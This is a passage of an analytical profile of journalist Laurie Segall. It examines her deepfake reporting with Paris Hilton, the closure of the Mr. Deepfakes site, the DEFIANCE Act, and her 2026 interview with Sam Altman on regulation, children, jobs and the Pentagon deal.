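Besides bringing an audience, Hilton appears in the series as a victim. She told Griffith that there are over 100,000 deepfake images of her online, and she pays a team to report them, one platform at a time. Chew had no such team to deal with hers. Together, their stories make a stronger case for better protection than either would alone. Hilton also told ITK, The Hill's celebrity column, that the short videos were for young people who "wouldn’t have watched a long-form documentary".

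The first of the 14 videos had 1.6 million views by the day of release, and Griffith reports 26 million views across Hilton's and Mostly Human Media's accounts after about a week. That total counts views of separate videos, so if everyone had watched all 14, it would represent fewer than two million people. The real number is probably higher, because many people would have seen only one or two. The totals also don't show how many viewers were the teenage girls Segall most wanted to reach.

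Segall had worried about losing nuance in such short videos, and she partly solved this by retelling the story in a longer, four-part version, released on the *Mostly Human* podcast in June. The first episode lasts 37 minutes, nearly as long as the whole TikTok series. She had promised the TikTok revenue to an organization for victims, but her company could still benefit from the investigation by using the material in its regular show.

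### Who closed the site?

Mr. Deepfakes went offline in May 2025, a year before the series came out. Tubefilter writes that this happened "thanks to Segall's investigation", and Brooker that her team's work eventually triggered it. The order of events makes both claims doubtful:

- By March 2024 Sidenty had identified the man as the site's owner. The Dutch newspaper Algemeen Dagblad contacted him, and he cut back his presence on social media.
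- In April 2024 the site began blocking visitors from Britain, where the government was planning a law against sexual deepfakes. Google pushed such sites down its search results the next month.
- In January 2025 the German magazine Der Spiegel said that it had identified the person behind the site as a 36-year-old hospital worker in Toronto, as 404 Media's *Mr. Deepfakes, the Biggest Deepfake Porn Site on the Internet*, notes.
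- In the spring of 2025 another group of journalists approached him for comment. They came from the investigative organization Bellingcat, the Canadian Broadcasting Corporation (CBC) and two Danish outlets, Politiken and TjekDet.
- On May 4 the site closed. A notice on its homepage blamed a "critical service provider" that had permanently ended its service, and a loss of data.
- On May 7 the four organizations published the man's identity. Bellingcat called him "a key administrator" of the site, which is a little more cautious than calling him its owner.

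Segall also confronted the man running the site, at the hospital, before it closed. She told Swisher that he then left social media but kept running the site, so the confrontation did not close it. He may have left social media because of the Dutch newspaper rather than Segall.

The journalists who published on May 7 have a stronger claim. In a post that day, the founder of Bellingcat (2025) wrote that the closure "seems related to our investigation", since it came soon after they had approached the man. That inference is sensible, but the only stated reason is the one in the notice, and 404 Media could not find out which provider had withdrawn or why. The provider may have been frightened by reporters' questions or by the new American law against publishing such images, which had just passed Congress. The site's owner may also have used the provider as an excuse to shut down before he was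 named.

Segall claims less credit for the site's closure than her press coverage gives her. She told Swisher that it closed because of "friction" from many directions, and listed the loss of British visitors, Google's decision, the loss of a server, the new law and CBC's investigation alongside her own. Griffith's statement that Segall "helped contribute" to the shutdown is about the strongest claim the evidence supports. She was one of several people who made it harder for the man to stay anonymous, and others had identified him before she did.

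People had told Segall that going after one site was whack-a-mole, but she now thinks that payment companies, search engines and hosts can make such a business very hard to run. This worked against Mr. Deepfakes, but it is unclear whether it reduced the number of deepfakes, since Swisher noted in July 2026 that sites and nudify apps were still multiplying.

The man lost his job at the hospital but has faced no legal consequences. Canadian police officers told Segall that there was no open investigation, although politicians in Denmark and the Netherlands had called for his extradition. In September 2025 an Australian court ordered one of the site's most prolific users to pay A$343,500 for posting deepfakes of Australian women.

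## What does she think about AI, and how does she question the people who build it?

Segall drew one of her hardest questions for Sam Altman, whose company, OpenAI, makes ChatGPT, from her work with deepfake victims. She interviewed him at his home for her podcast, *Mostly Human*, and released the conversation on April 2, 2026. The interview is the best single guide to her opinions about AI because she later explained where she had pushed him and where they disagreed, in Katie Couric Media's *Inside Sam Altman’s Revealing New Interview*. On several subjects, though, she only asked questions, which could easily be mistaken for her views.

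### State laws

In March 2025 OpenAI asked the federal government for relief from "overly burdensome state laws" on AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. States had 741 AI bills pending, and Congress had not passed an AI law. When Segall challenged Altman on this, he answered, "I think we disagree on this," and she says they do. She told Katie Couric Media that she had spent countless hours with deepfake victims who had only state laws to turn to, because federal law tends to lag.

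Segall is clearly stating her own view here, and history supports it on deepfakes, since Congress did not make publishing them a crime until 2025.

Altman's position is more reasonable than the exchange makes it sound. He said in June 2025 that government clearly needed to do "something around the really risky capabilities" of AI, according to The Star's *Takeaways from Hard Fork's interview with OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2025). He objected that rules varying from state to state would make it difficult to offer services. Such rules would be a problem for a company that runs one chatbot for the whole country, because it might have to build different versions for different states.

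But this is hardly an argument against the laws Segall had in mind. A state can punish a man for posting a fake nude of his neighbor without requiring OpenAI to redesign ChatGPT. Congress could limit the states' power over how companies build AI and leave state deepfake laws in place. Segall and Altman would probably still disagree about state rules for AI products, since Congress may be slow to regulate those too.

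### The DEFIANCE Act

Segall wants federal laws as well. On Kara Swisher's panel she welcomed the Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove sexual images posted without consent. She thought it would help parents and schools warn teenagers that they could get into real trouble, but she doubted it would solve the problem. Carrie Goldberg, the victims' lawyer, pointed out that victims can't sue a platform that misses the deadline.

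Segall hopes Congress will also pass the DEFIANCE Act (the Disrupt Explicit Forged Images and Non-Consensual Edits Act). Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)*, a guide to where members of Congress stand, sets out its main terms:

- Victims could sue anyone who knowingly made or shared a sexual deepfake of them without their consent, asked for one and received it, or kept one intending to share it.
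- Damages would be $150,000, or $250,000 if the deepfake was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. A victim could instead claim actual losses, including the defendant's profits.
- Victims would have 10 years to sue, counting from when they found the image or turned 18, whichever came later.
- State laws that protect victims at least as well would stay in force.

The Senate passed the bill on January 13, 2026, but the House had still not voted on it by early December. Paris Hilton, Segall's partner on the deepfake series, went back to Washington in November to ask for a vote, as CBS News reported in *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). If the House breaks for the year without voting, supporters will have to start over, according to *Pass the DEFIANCE Act!*, a campaign page from the digital rights group Fight for the Future.

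The bill would probably help some of the women in Segall's reporting much less than the damages suggest, because a victim has to know whom to sue. Joanne Chew could not have sued the owner of Mr. Deepfakes while he was anonymous, and it took reporters in several countries to name him. He also lived in Canada, where an American judgment would be harder to collect. The bill would work better against someone the victim knows, like the family friend who made deepfakes of about 80 women in one community.

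The DEFIANCE Act also does little about platforms. The Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez, Lee Join House Members and Advocates in Calling to Pass DEFIANCE Act* (2026) describes it as a right to sue "individuals". Segall wants technology companies to face more serious consequences too, and agrees with Goldberg that they should be liable. Section 230, a US law, broadly protects platforms from lawsuits over what their users post. Goldberg is trying to get around it by arguing that Grok, the chatbot on X, made the images itself and is a defective product.

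V.S. Subrahmanian, a computer scientist on the same panel, was more cautious. He said that some platforms spend heavily on detecting deepfakes and that no detector will ever be perfect. He also had mixed feelings about criminalizing 13-year-olds, and wanted schools to teach the subject first. Segall replied that boys can't really be expected to know better while social media shows them nudify apps. Swisher cited a survey of about 550 American teenagers in which over half had made at least one image with such a tool. If that is even roughly right, taking teenagers to court one at a time won't achieve much, and both Subrahmanian's lessons and Segall's pressure on companies look more promising.

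### Children

The part of the Altman interview that spread most widely was about their sons. Segall told him that "you're raising my son, too", because his technology would be part of every area of the boy's life. "I hope you don't let him use it yet," Altman said. She said she absolutely wasn't letting him, and asked when Altman's own son would start. "Not for a while," he answered, as Hall (2026) reports in *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman tells interviewer she shouldn't let her son use AI yet*.

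This is a striking thing to hear from the head of OpenAI, but it concedes little, because his son was born in 2025 and few parents want a one-year-old to use a chatbot. Segall also played Altman a clip of her first guest, Dr. Becky. According to iHeartMedia's *Veteran Tech Journalist And Mostly Human Ceo Laurie Segall Sits Down Exclusively* (2026), the clip prompted him to discuss his conversations with his son about AI. It is harder to decide what to do about teenagers, like the 14-year-old whose mother Segall had interviewed in 2024.

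Segall also asked Altman whether children need friction, meaning the effort of working things out for themselves, and whether AI gives them too many shortcuts. She seems worried about this but didn't claim to know the answer. Altman believes AI could benefit children in the long run, according to Mostly Human's *The Power and Responsibility of Sam Altman*. He told Segall that his views had changed most on algorithmic feeds and iPads for small children.

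### Incentives and jobs

Segall asked Altman whether the way AI companies make money is compatible with a healthier society. His most useful answer was about Sora, the video generator OpenAI had just shut down. He said the company shut it down because it was short of computing power, but that it had earlier considered putting Sora into ChatGPT and realized this would lead to "a bunch of decisions to win that we just didn't want to make".

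Altman accepts that a product can push a company into behavior its own leaders dislike. Segall took much the same view of companion chatbots in 2024. Altman gave up little by admitting this, though, since OpenAI needed the computing power anyway.

She was much more definite about jobs. "AI will lead to a tremendous amount of job loss," she told Katie Couric Media. Altman agreed that the near term would be disruptive and said society would need new economic models. A month later he told a conference in Sydney that he had expected AI to eliminate more entry-level office jobs by then than it had, according to TechRadar's *'I'm delighted to be wrong about this'*. He was talking about jobs already lost, so Segall may still be right, but her prediction is hard to check because she gave no number or date.

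Segall is most optimistic about AI helping people start companies. Altman told her he thinks one person has already built a billion-dollar company with AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own. She called the prospect "incredibly exciting", more for small business owners and people who lack the skills or contacts to start something than for the billionaire. This is a natural view for someone who spent her twenties among founders and then became one. She also recognizes that if one person can do the work of a whole company, the company needs fewer employees.

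### The Pentagon deal

At the end of February 2026, OpenAI agreed to let the American military use its models on classified networks. Fortune (2026) reported that its rival Anthropic had turned down a similar agreement hours earlier. Anthropic wanted the contract to rule out mass surveillance of Americans and weapons that can strike without human oversight. Altman had supported Anthropic's position earlier that week, so many people were angry with him, and some began a campaign to move ChatGPT users to Anthropic's chatbot, Claude.

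Segall pressed Altman on his red lines and asked whether the Trump administration's use of the technology concerned him. He conceded that he had "miscalibrated" the public's mistrust and wished he had announced the deal differently, but he did not regret the deal itself. He argued that governments should be more powerful than AI companies, and that the industry can't build the technology that will decide future wars and then refuse to give it to the government.

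That is a serious argument, especially for anyone who dislikes a few executives controlling AI, but it doesn't answer the question about red lines. A government can be more powerful than its suppliers and still accept written limits on what it buys. Anthropic had asked for limits, not a ban on military work.

Segall probably has doubts about the deal, but she left them as questions and has not said it was wrong. She told Katie Couric Media that "the devil is in the details" and mentioned public unease about immigration enforcement and the war in Iran.

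### Catastrophic risk

Altman raised the largest danger himself. He told Segall, "My highest order bit is to not destroy the world with AI," meaning that this is his top priority. She didn't mention the remark when Katie Couric Media asked what had surprised or unsettled her.

Segall does not seem to have taken a position on whether people could lose control of AI, or on how likely a catastrophe is. The closest she has come was on Swisher's panel, when she complained about people in Silicon Valley who sit around discussing AGI (artificial general intelligence) and what happens when AI becomes smarter than humans. "It really doesn't matter," she said, because children were already killing themselves over sextortion using deepfakes, a form of blackmail.

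This is a fair complaint about attention, since victims had spent years hearing that their problem wasn't real. But the claim about risk is weak, because harm today is no evidence that there won't be worse harm later. Segall had told Subrahmanian in the same discussion that "two things can be true", which applies here too. She often blames deepfake abuse on companies releasing technology quickly without guardrails, and that is also a large part of why other people worry about catastrophe.

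### What access gets her

When Katie Couric Media asked Segall how she balances access with accountability, she talked mostly about access. She said her long history with founders lets her go deeper with them and helps the audience understand their thinking. She has known Altman for more than 15 years.

Her earlier interview with Sam Altman, for *First Contact*, shows both the value of this and how her questions have changed. The description in Mostly Human's *Sam Altman* suggests that the interview was sympathetic. He talked about coming out as gay in high school in St. Louis, whether humans and AI might one day combine, and his belief that technology would cause more disruption in the coming decade than it had in the previous one. OpenAI was then his "next act". By 2026 it was one of the most powerful companies in the industry, and Segall was asking how it was affecting everyone else.

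Critics of access journalism usually object that a reporter who wants a guest to return has a reason to go easy on him, perhaps without noticing. The publicity for the 2026 interview gives this some support. iHeartMedia promised "a rare window" into the man himself and listed his thoughts on parenting alongside the Pentagon deal. A chief executive may answer a fellow parent more frankly, but he also gets to come across as a thoughtful father when he might have been defending his product.

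Still, by her account Segall pressed Altman on the deal and argued with him about state laws. His quoted answers show that he had to defend himself over the deal and openly disagreed with her about the laws. Her argument about the laws came from the time she had spent with deepfake victims and owed very little to her long acquaintance with Altman. Any reporter who had done that work could have made it. Knowing him probably helped her get the interview, and certainly made the exchange about their sons easier. Her reporting on people he has never met is a better safeguard against going easy on him.

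### Working with campaigners

That reporting is difficult in its own way because some of Segall's partners are campaigners. Hilton spoke in support of the DEFIANCE Act at a press conference in January 2026, four months before the deepfake series came out. By November she was also chief advocacy officer of Loti, a company launching an app that helps people find and act on misuse of their faces online. Hilton (2026) writes in *Taking down my deepfakes isn’t enough* that Loti has found more than 105,000 sexual deepfakes of her and that more than 74,000 are gone.

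Segall doesn't pretend to be neutral. She has campaigned as well as reported since the owner of Mr. Deepfakes walked away from her. She told Swisher she decided then that she would have to talk about the subject to everyone who would listen, and that the culture had to change.

The reporting may still be accurate. Chew's face was on those images whatever anyone thinks of the bill, and both Segall and Hilton are open about what they want. The greater risk is omission, because a reporter working with Hilton has less reason to dwell on the bill's weakness against anonymous foreigners, or to ask why about 30,000 of the deepfakes Loti found had not been taken down.

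The risk is fairly small with the DEFIANCE Act. The Senate passed it unanimously, and Fight for the Future, which campaigns against online censorship, thinks it is specific enough not to restrict free speech. The risk is greater with state AI laws, because Segall has taken a side in a real dispute and her listeners depend on her to present the other side fairly. Having Altman on her show to disagree with her was a good way to do that.
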